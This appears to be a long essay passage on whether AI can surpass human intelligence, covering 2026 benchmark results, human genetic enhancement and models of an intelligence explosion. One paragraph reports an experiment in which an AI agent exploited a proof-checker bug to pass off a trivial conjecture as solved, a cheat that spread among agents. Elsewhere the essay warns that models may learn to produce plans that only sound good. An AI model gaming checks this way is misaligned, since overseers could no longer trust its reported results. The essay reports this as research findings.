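Human brains have stayed their current size largely because of biological constraints. Sotala mentions the width of the birth canal, the large amount of energy that neurons use and the slowness of their signals. Wiring also takes up a growing share of a brain's volume as it gains neurons, and the ion channels that produce neural signals are unreliable. Computers have different limits. It would be an odd coincidence if greater intelligence stopped being useful at the point where biology stopped human brains from growing.

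Greater ability also goes with greater achievement among very able people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed more than 5,000 gifted people in the United States, and researchers used it to test whether differences within the top 1 per cent of ability still matter. In the lowest quarter of that group, 20 per cent earned doctorates and 0.4 per cent won tenure at a leading American university, compared with 32 per cent and 3 per cent in the highest quarter. The benefits of greater ability show no sign of fading within this narrow range, although these are correlations and the benefits could fade just beyond it.

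The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Much of the intelligence humans gained through evolution must therefore have come from better organisation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Sotala cites, concludes that steady gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware.

Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion from a more abstract starting point. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of possible intelligence. He also doubts that human designers would be unable to build AI more intelligent than themselves. If they reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as better learning algorithms but not brain emulation, they can probably use the same method to go further.

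Another obstacle Chalmers considers is diminishing returns, where each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one. This would mainly affect how fast AI improves, though it could also stop the improvement if returns shrank quickly enough. He concludes that people are more likely to refuse to build superintelligence than to try and fail.

The second step is therefore weak as a claim about conceptual limits, but it could still hold in practice if methods that learn from people cannot go much beyond what people know.

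### Whether groups would stop there too

If single systems level off at the human level while computing power keeps growing, developers could run more and more of them. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AI systems in operation could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand systems would become almost 16 million in three years.

Human groups outperform individuals partly because they divide the work and their members specialise. For example, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. AI groups could divide work in the same way and communicate much faster. An AI chief executive could talk to more or less every employee in a large company, whereas a human one has to rely on layers of managers to pass information along.

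It is less clear that groups of AIs would gain much from specialising. Today's groups mostly consist of copies of one general-purpose model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues say that most of these groups' efficiency comes from working in parallel, and they do not know how much near-identical systems can gain from cooperating. A false belief can also spread quickly through such a group. For problems that grow exponentially harder with size, running more copies barely helps unless one of them finds a shortcut.

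The third step, though, is true only if AI groups are no better than the best human organisations at almost everything. That is hard to believe, because a group could have millions of AIs that don't tire and can share what they learn. The third step is probably false for any task that can be divided into parts, but we don't know whether it is true for tasks that depend on a single deep insight.

### The results of 2026

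Mathematics is where AI has come closest to showing that it can surpass the best human thinkers. Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer be used to rank the strongest models.

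Unlike benchmark problems, open problems have no known answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

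Other results were fewer but more famous. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof from OpenAI that a solution to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can become infinite in a finite time. They also mention a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the advantages of quantum computers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought since 1859, came in November 2026.

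The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests a gain in quality and not only in speed, because generations of excellent mathematicians had ample time to find one and failed. But a mathematician worked with Claude on the proof, so it is evidence of what a person and a machine can do together. OpenAI's manuscripts are better evidence about machines working alone, though a model can make many attempts in response to a single prompt. These results rule out a plateau at the level of the best mathematicians, at least for finding proofs.

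ARC-AGI-3 tests a different ability, which is discovering the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments by acting in them. At launch in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. On a setup adapted for OpenAI's models it scored 100 per cent, the first perfect score, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

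The standard scores are the better guide to how a model copes with something new, because an adapted setup may solve part of the problem for it. Neither set of scores can show that a machine has gone far beyond people, because people can complete the test. The scores still matter because learning the rules of an unfamiliar situation was one of AI's clearest weaknesses, and most of the gap closed in eight months.

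### Where nobody can check the answer

Software can often check a proof, so a model can keep learning from its successful attempts after it has surpassed the people it learned from. FrontierMath answers and games of Go are also easy to check. AI's record in 2026 is therefore good evidence that it can go well beyond people in fields where success can be checked reliably.

Without an objective measure of performance, developers have to rely on human opinion, which becomes less useful as the systems improve. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. For example, a model might propose a plan for reforming a country's health service that is better than any expert could devise. Experts may be unable to tell it from a plan that merely sounds better, and if they reward the wrong one, the next model will learn to produce plans that sound good.

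Even automatic checking can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a conjecture for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to penalise those that cheated.

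One possible remedy is to make AI systems compete against each other, as chess programmers do with their programs. Another is to judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. That would be closer to what people want, but the results come slowly and can be disputed.

As Shanteau's list of professions suggests, many of the fields in which machines would get little feedback also give people little, and human experts are often poor at them. A machine may not need much intelligence to outperform an average stockbroker or parole officer, but going far beyond the best conceivable human judgement may be impossible if the field has few regularities to learn. Slow progress by AI in such a field could therefore be due to either a lack of feedback or a lack of regularities, and the results so far don't show which.

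### The sceptics' case

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that AI may plateau at about the human level because today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and computation alone cannot produce fundamentally new ones. In his view, forming a new concept requires an agent that experiences the world and connects its experience to symbols. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the abstraction barrier. If it is correct, high benchmark scores show that models have mastered human knowledge but give little reason to expect them to go beyond it.

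If a modern model were trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contained only the science known before Newton, it seems very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity without calculus or a concept of gravitation. Demis Hassabis has proposed a similar test of whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could discover general relativity. In 2025 he said that no existing system could.

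The philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity helps explain why a sceptic might be unmoved by the proofs of 2026. Boden distinguishes creating a new way of thinking from exploring an existing one or combining familiar ideas. A proof of an old conjecture can be a brilliant example of exploration, but people came up with the conjecture and most of the concepts in it.

However, the thought experiment is a weaker objection than it looks, because no human reader of pre-Newtonian books discovered general relativity either. The discovery took centuries of work by many people, who built instruments and ran experiments, and a fair comparison would let AI do the same. If new concepts have to come from contact with the physical world, AI may need sensors and laboratories, and its progress may be no faster than its experiments. That would be a reason to expect slow gains rather than none. Lerchner's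 stronger claim, that no computation can form new concepts without experience, would rule out more, but it rests on a disputed view of the mind.

Other sceptics reject the idea that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human abilities have long depended more on technology than on biology, and that AI is another technology people can use. They therefore compare AI alone with trained people who have good tools, and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This version of the second step is more modest and more plausible, because it claims that people are near the limit only in certain fields.

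Comparing AI with people who have good tools reveals little about the people's own abilities once the tools do most of the thinking. But the objection to ranking intelligence on a single scale is sound, and it also counts against the argument that AI will plateau at human level. Without a single scale, there is no overall human level for AI to stop at or exceed. Each ability has its own limit, and the best people may be close to some of those limits and far from others. In mathematics, they were far enough from the limit for AI to settle questions that people had failed to answer for generations, but the best election forecasters may be very close to theirs.

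## How much people themselves could be enhanced

If the best people are far from the limit in some fields, more capable people could close part of the gap without help from machines. Proposals for producing them include selecting embryos, repeating the selection over several laboratory-grown generations, editing genes and connecting brains to computers. Brain emulation would copy a person into software. Several of these methods could only produce more people like the most capable people alive today, which is not a large gain in intelligence under the definition used in the argument being tested.

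Research on the genetic methods usually measures ability by IQ, which compares a person's test results with everyone else's. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so about one person in 44 scores above 130 and one in 740 above 145.

### Choosing the best of several embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many small genetic differences on a trait. Parents who want a more intelligent child can then choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence to be transferred to the womb first.

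The predicted IQs of one couple's embryos follow a bell curve, so on average the best of n embryos beats a randomly chosen one by

gain = m(n) × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the predictions among that couple's embryos, and m(n) is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For ten draws, m is 1.54. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) sets s at 7.5 IQ points, so choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the expected score by 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) compares that gain to the difference between a clerical job and a professional one.

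Everything then depends on s, which in turn depends on how good the score is:

s = 15 × √(R² / 2)

R² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score accounts for. It is divided by two because siblings have only half the genetic variance of the population. A spread of 7.5 points requires an R² of one half. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016), traces that R² to a 2011 estimate of what all common genetic variants together could explain, but no actual score came close to it.

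Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that did exist. It explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability in a group of young Greek men, which makes s only 2.2 points. They paired genomes from the group at random to create 500 imaginary couples, simulated ten embryos for each, and found an average gain of about 3 points. With five embryos, the usual yield of an IVF cycle, the gain was about 2.5. The formula gives slightly higher figures for ten embryos:

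| Embryos | m(n) | Gain if s = 7.5 (Shulman and Bostrom) | Gain if s = 2.2 (the 2019 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.1 |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, because each new best embryo is harder to find and improves on the last by less.

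These are averages, and individual children vary widely around them. Karavani and colleagues considered using a future score that explained 15 per cent of the variation to choose among ten embryos from average parents. If the score and the parents' IQs together accounted for everything genes contribute, which is a generous assumption, the chosen child's IQ would have a 95 per cent chance of falling between 88 and 125. For an unselected child, predicted from the parents' IQs alone, the range would be 73 to 127. About one selected child in four would still be below average. The researchers also looked at height in 28 families with about ten grown children each. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

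### How good the scores are now

A score that predicts well across a population may predict less well within a family. Some genetic variants are more common among people who grew up with educated parents, so a score can reflect the benefit of that upbringing as well as any effect of the genes. A couple's embryos would have the same upbringing, so that part of the score doesn't help choose between them. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* stresses that companies therefore have to test their scores on siblings.

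A sceptical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates that using a polygenic score to choose among ten embryos would add at most about 6 IQ points. The estimate is based on a large sibling study published in 2022, in which common genetic variants explained 14 per cent of the variation in IQ after family background was removed. The essay treats this as the upper limit for any score based on common variants, however much data is used. It also notes that one person's result on the same IQ test typically changes by 8 points within a month.

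That last fact also means the essay's ceiling may be too low, because noisy test results make genes seem to explain less of the underlying ability than they do. Branwen gives the example of a 13-question reasoning test with a reliability of 0.65, where 1 would mean no noise. Common variants explained 31 per cent of the variation in the results, which implies that they explain 0.31 / 0.65, or 48 per cent, of the variation in what the test was meant to measure. If the tests in the sibling study were equally noisy, the ceiling would rise to about 22 per cent and the best of ten would gain about 7.5 points.

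Newer commercial scores seem to be approaching that level. When siblings differ by one standard deviation on one of these scores, they differ on average by 0.36 standard deviations on a short reasoning test, or about 0.45 after correcting for noise. The corrected figure implies a gain of about 5.5 points from selecting among five embryos and 7 from selecting among ten. The developers keep their method secret, so outsiders cannot check how well it predicts. Even if the figures hold up, both gains are well short of 11.5 points.

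Real patients would gain less, because some embryos are lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage, and the best one may be among them. When Branwen added loss rates from two groups of IVF patients to a model using the best score available in 2016, the expected gain fell from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7. Better scores would raise these figures, but older mothers would gain less because they produce fewer embryos.

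Companies already sell this kind of screening in the United States. British law allows embryo screening only to prevent serious disease, as Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* explains. Professional societies have warned that polygenic screening is not ready for clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review. The first child born after polygenic screening of any kind was born in 2020, so for some years the evidence will have to come from models and from adults who were not selected as embryos.

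### Several generations in a laboratory

Selection would be far more powerful if people could repeat it, as wheat breeders do. Carl Shulman described a way to do this in 2009, now known as iterated embryo selection (EA Forum, *Iterated embryo selection*). Scientists would score a batch of embryos and keep the best. They would take stem cells from those, turn the cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, and cross them to make a new batch. They would repeat this for several generations, with no one being born in between, and then implant an embryo from the last batch.

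If each round of embryo selection gained 11.5 points, five rounds would add 57 points in two and a half years. With today's better commercial scores, five rounds would add about 36. Both totals assume that the spread among embryos stays the same, but selection gradually uses up that variation. The scores would also become less accurate, because most of the variants in them only lie near the ones that affect the brain on the genome, and each round of genetic reshuffling separates some of them.

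Parents would have reasons to hesitate. Shulman and Bostrom point out that avoiding inbreeding would require either many donors or a lot of work to remove harmful recessive genes. The children would therefore be less closely related to the couple raising them. Branwen guesses that a programme would cost between $1 million and $100 million, too much for each couple to have its own.

The main technical obstacle is making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Most of the progress has been in mice and rats. Even partial success would help, because a couple with hundreds of embryos could do one round of ordinary selection. Branwen expects that to be worth one or two standard deviations in practice. This is optimistic on present evidence, because with the newer commercial scores the best of 500 embryos would gain about 14 IQ points, just under one standard deviation.

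### Editing many genes at once

Selection can only choose among combinations that the parents' genes produce, while editing could put in the favourable version of a gene wherever it was missing.

A simple model shows why some people expect enormous gains in IQ. Suppose that 10,000 sites in the genome account for half the variance in IQ, that each site has a good and a bad version that are equally common, and that every site has the same effect. Everyone carries two copies of each site, so the average person has 10,000 good copies out of 20,000. The number of good copies has a standard deviation of √(20,000 × ½ × ½), or about 71. Half the variance in IQ corresponds to a standard deviation of 10.6 points, so each good copy is worth 10.6 / 71, or 0.15 points. Replacing 300 bad copies with good ones would add 45 points. People differ far less than the model would allow because nearly everyone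 has close to 10,000 good copies.

Real genetic variants differ in the size of their effects, and someone editing a genome would start with the largest. *How to Make Superbabies*, an optimistic essay, claims that 300 edits, guided by data from a million genomes paired with IQ scores, could give someone a stronger predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived, though it says this would not guarantee genius.

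The closest thing to a scientific estimate of how much people could be enhanced concerns disease. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) modelled the effect of editing up to ten variants for each of several conditions. In the model, the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease fell from 5 per cent to under 0.6 per cent, and five edits lowered LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by about five standard deviations. But cholesterol is an unusually easy target because a few rare variants have very large protective effects. Ten edits changed blood pressure by only about one standard deviation, and intelligence depends on thousands of variants with small effects.

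Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of relevant sites might become technically possible in about 30 years. Engineered editing tools can already make dozens of changes in one cell, but they sometimes cut in the wrong place. Geneticists also don't know which variants are causal. If half the 300 edits in the simple model changed non-causal variants, the gain would be halved, and those edits might do harm elsewhere.

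Small effects may also stop adding up so far from the normal range. Studies of human populations and breeding experiments in animals suggest that most genetic effects do add up, but those studies only cover combinations that occur in living populations. Visscher and colleagues found that a very large change in one trait could seriously reduce health or fertility if evolution has been holding that trait near a middle value. It is therefore unclear whether an embryo with 300 edits would become a brilliant person, or even survive.

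### Connecting brains to computers

Brain implants would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Electrodes pick up the activity of neurons and a computer translates it into actions, which has let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech. These devices restore abilities that most people already have, and none has been shown to make a healthy person better at reasoning.

One limit on enhancing people with brain implants is the number of neurons an implant can reach. The best probes record several thousand at once (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*), which is less than one in ten million of the neurons in a human brain. Writing information into the brain is even harder, because each brain stores knowledge differently.

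A faster connection between brain and computer might not help much even if engineers could build one. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the eyes already deliver information far faster than people can make sense of it, and that an external computer offers most of the benefits of an implanted one without the surgery. An implant that only sped up typing or searching would let people work faster without improving the quality of their thinking. Improving quality would require something like a larger working memory, and nobody knows how to connect extra memory so that a person could think with it. There is no sound basis for estimating the size of the gain.

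### Copying a brain into software

Brain emulation needs a record of how the neurons behave, a map of how they connect, and a model that combines the two. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, from a simulation, which only reproduces the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent something plausible, while an emulation would either remember the event or not.

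Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. Microscopes can now track activity in nearly all the neurons of a larval zebrafish, and in about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. But no method has captured every individual signal from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal, including *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 of them.

Mapping the connections destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Researchers have complete maps of the worm and of several adult fruit flies, and are correcting maps of larval zebrafish. AI now does most of the tracing, which has helped reduce the cost from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for the zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost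 at today's prices would be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled.

Brain models are less advanced than brain maps. Models of the worm reproduce particular behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known activity of some circuits. Computers have run networks nearly as large as the human brain, but with simplified neurons and without any actual person's wiring. A wiring diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts, and it usually omits the chemicals that change how whole regions respond. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know which of these details a faithful emulation needs, and estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

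Chalmers observed that a successful brain emulation would be no more intelligent than the original. Many fast copies could still change the economy, but exceeding the human range of intelligence would require further changes to the emulated brain.

### Within today's range or beyond it

If IQ followed a bell curve across eight billion people, the highest score would be about 195. Scores above that have no clear meaning, because IQ measures how a person ranks among other people and there would be nobody at that level to compare with. No experiment has provided evidence on whether repeated selection and editing could produce a mind that understands things today's most able people never could, and adding up IQ points cannot answer that question.

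The dates below assume that people begin research at 25 and that each technique arrives when its more hopeful advocates expect.

| Method | Average gain | Beyond today's best? | Researchers by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 to 10 embryos | About 2.5 to 7 points | No | Early 2050s |
| Best of several hundred embryos | About 14 points, more with better scores | No, except in rare families | About 2060 |
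| Repeated selection | Possibly several standard deviations | Possibly | 2060s or later |
| Editing hundreds of sites | Unknown, possibly very large | Possibly | About 2080 |
| Brain implants | None shown in healthy people | Unknown | No wait for a child to grow up |
| Brain emulation | None in quality | Only with further changes | Unknown |

Repeated selection and large-scale editing are the only biological routes to a large gain. Both depend on techniques that do not yet work in humans, so it would be rash to rely on them. It would be equally rash to rule them out, because both are physically possible and known biology gives some reason to expect gains.

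### Objections to genetic enhancement

The scores come mostly from studies of people with European ancestry and predict considerably less well for other people, as Carmi Lab acknowledges. Larger and more varied studies should narrow the gap. Until they do, the benefits would go mainly to families of European ancestry.

Confounding is harder to remove. The sceptical essay cites an analysis of British data in which the direct effects of genetic variants on children's cognitive ability correlated at −0.59 with the apparent effects of the same variants in their parents. Taken literally, this means that variants that help a child do better also tend to make parents raise children who do worse. A flaw in the data is more likely, but nobody has identified it. Testing scores on siblings guards against the simplest version of the problem, and the commercial score described above passed such a test.

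Selecting embryos for one trait may also change others. Carmi Lab warns that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with a greater risk of anorexia and autism. Branwen replies that the variants linked to intelligence mostly go with better health, and that parents can include disease risks in the score they use to choose. Including them reduces the gain in IQ, since the embryo with the best overall score will rarely be the best on every trait. The side effects of a gain of a few points are probably small too, but nobody knows whether that would hold for a gain of sixty.

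One ethical objection is that eugenics in the early twentieth century led to forced sterilisation and then to mass murder. Visscher and colleagues worry more about inequality, because expensive editing would give rich families a biological advantage on top of the advantages they already have. One of them, the philosopher Julian Savulescu, has argued elsewhere that parents ought to choose the child with the best prospects. These objections may lead people to refuse enhancement, but a refusal would not settle what is technically achievable.

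The main limitation of genetic enhancement is how long it takes to have an effect. A child conceived this year will be about two when Hassabis expects AGI, and will not be doing research until the 2050s. Enhancement could affect what follows human-level AI only if AI took decades longer than its developers expect, or if governments held it back for that long. If governments did hold AI back, enhancement might matter a good deal, and any limit on AI tied to human ability would rise as people became more capable.

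### A society with many more very able people

Even if the techniques that work never take anyone past today's best, they could still change how many people come near that level. In a country of 100 million, about 135,000 people have an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 10 points, about 980,000 would, measured on the old scale. A cap at the level of the country's present best would lower the scores of only about forty of them.

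A small shift in the average has this effect because the bell curve falls so steeply at its edge. The extra people could contribute a great deal to science, given that the study of gifted Americans found far more doctorates and tenured professors at the top of its range than at the bottom. They would also differ from one another in their ideas and blind spots, unlike a million copies of one researcher.

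Branwen doubts, however, that more than a tenth of American parents would ever use IVF to select embryos. If a tenth did, and their children gained 6 IQ points each, the number of children with IQs above 145 would rise by only about a quarter. Shulman and Bostrom expect embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

The rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century is another reason for caution. Average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the century, according to the reading-group guide *SRG 4*. Seventy years at that rate makes 21 points, which should have multiplied the number of people above 145 on the original scale by about forty, yet there is little sign of forty times as many great scientists. Either the tests were partly measuring something else, such as familiarity with abstract puzzles, or the number of exceptionally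 talented people depends on more than the average score. Genetic gains might be more reliable, because they come from differences that already distinguish able people from others, but the arithmetic of the bell curve is too simple to trust on its own.

A society that got the full sevenfold increase would probably have faster science, better-run institutions and fierce competition for the positions that very able people want. If only some families had paid for the advantage, their children might hold most of those positions. The society would be richer and perhaps more divided, and after a century it might differ from ours as much as ours differs from that of 1926. This would count against the second premise of the argument under test if a change of that size, spread over several generations, is great enough to qualify.

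## Whether gains would compound, and how fast

A child with edited genes would need about 25 years to grow up and start improving the methods of gene editing, while a new AI model takes months to build. If each model helped to build the next, gains in AI could compound within a few years, which is why many people expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the idea in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The argument, in a passage that Ord quotes, runs roughly as follows:

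1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than people are.
3. So it could design a machine better than any that people could design, including itself.
4. Its successor could do the same, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

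The first three steps are plausible if people designed the original machine, since a better designer could presumably improve on their best work. The fourth is weaker, because each machine may be only slightly better than the last. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent more capable than the first, the third is 5 per cent more capable than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvements would never stop, but no machine would ever be more than 22 per cent more capable than the original.

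Good also started from a machine already far beyond human ability. Current discussions usually start with less capable AI and consider recursive self-improvement, in which AI does some or all of the research that produces better AI. Ord uses the term whether people still do nearly all of that work or none of it.

### The growth equation

Whether the gains shrink or grow depends on how much a more capable system speeds up its own improvement. Economists often model this with the equation

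dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the AI's capability, k sets the initial pace, and r determines the shape of the curve. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate falls over time. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

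Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. For any r other than 1, the solution is

A(t) = (1 + (1 − r) × t)^(1/(1 − r))

and for r = 1 it is e^t. Small differences in r then have large effects:

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the three curves are so close that we could hardly tell them apart with the rough measures of AI capability now in use. Ord argues more generally that no finite stretch of growth can prove or rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the equation, because weak returns at one stage may become strong later, or the reverse.

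Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. He compares it to the singularities in physical models, which indicate that something the model leaves out must take over before that point.

### Deriving the exponent

One way to derive r starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for crowding, since researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.3, the percentage growth rate of A falls by about 19 per cent each time A doubles, given the same group of researchers.

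With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. That is below 1, so the percentage growth rate falls. The result can be different if AI does the research. Suppose that an AI system can do research about as well as a person, and let A measure how efficiently it runs, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The labour available is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

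dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant that corresponds to k. The exponent r is then 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, r is 1.2. Each doubling of A doubles the labour, which raises the growth rate by 41 per cent, but ideas also become harder to find, which lowers it by 19 per cent. Together, these raise the growth rate by about 15 per cent. If β is 0.7 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13 per cent. An explosion therefore depends on whether the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and both parameters are hard to measure.

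### Growth without smarter minds

In this derivation, the AI researchers stay about as good as people throughout, and only the compute needed to run each one falls. If their efficiency rose 3,125-fold, a company with enough chips for 10,000 AI researchers could run about 31 million on the same chips, and none would need to be cleverer than the original 10,000. Models like this describe what Ord calls a labour explosion.

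He regards them as a lower bound on what might happen, because AI researchers could also look for ways to make AI more intelligent. That option depends on large gains in intelligence being technically achievable, but the labour explosion could go ahead without them. This counts against the view that nothing much can happen without superhuman minds.

A labour explosion would not guarantee better minds either. Ord points out that even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce systems that do well on tasks whose results no program can score.

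### Why generation time matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI system got slightly better every second and immediately used the gain to improve itself further. In practice, improvements come in rounds. A developer trains a model, the model helps with research, and the results go into the next model. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

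If the generation time stays fixed, growth can still accelerate, but it cannot reach a singularity, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit into any period. Suppose r = 1.2 again, but the AI can put its improvements to use only once every six months. Its capability is about 72 times the starting level after four years and about 372 times after five, whereas the continuous equation gave 3,125 times after four years and infinity after five.

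A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this could happen. Suppose computing speeds double in two years, and AI researchers running on the faster computers then need only one year to double them again. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and the total never exceeds four years.

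A singularity requires the rounds of improvement to shorten quickly. If they last one year, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, their total length has no upper limit, and only a finite number, about 12,000, fit into the first ten years. The amount each round adds matters surprisingly little. Adding the same small amount each time produces a singularity if the rounds shorten fast enough, and even enormous gains in every round won't produce one if they don't.

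Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and check its work, in seconds. But if nothing else changed, it would soon run out of improvements to make.

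Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can fall no further, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows and capability reaches a plateau, which might lie well below the limits of intelligence. Ord suggests that governments require leading developers to report how long each generation takes.

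An eventual plateau would do little to help people cope with rapid change in the earlier phases. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, and progress otherwise followed the same course, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doubts that growth would keep accelerating long enough for that to happen. He argues that growth rarely keeps accelerating, so anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence, and he does not think Chalmers or Bostrom has provided it.

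Part of his case is that good ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This finding looks less discouraging if AI supplies the researchers. Over roughly four decades, transistor density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. Keeping up the pace therefore took about 15 per cent more research effort with each doubling of density. If each doubling also doubled the supply of AI researchers, the supply would grow much faster than needed. In Jones's model, β would be about a fifth of λ, and r would be above 1. The ratio might be less favourable for AI software than for chips, but ideas getting harder to find does not by itself prevent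 an explosion.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. When a process has many parts, the part that is hardest to speed up limits how fast the whole can go. If AI did 90 per cent of research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be ten times as fast, and making the AI better at its share would not speed it up further. Jones's model has labour as its only input, but AI research also requires computing power for experiments, so a million extra researchers may achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips.

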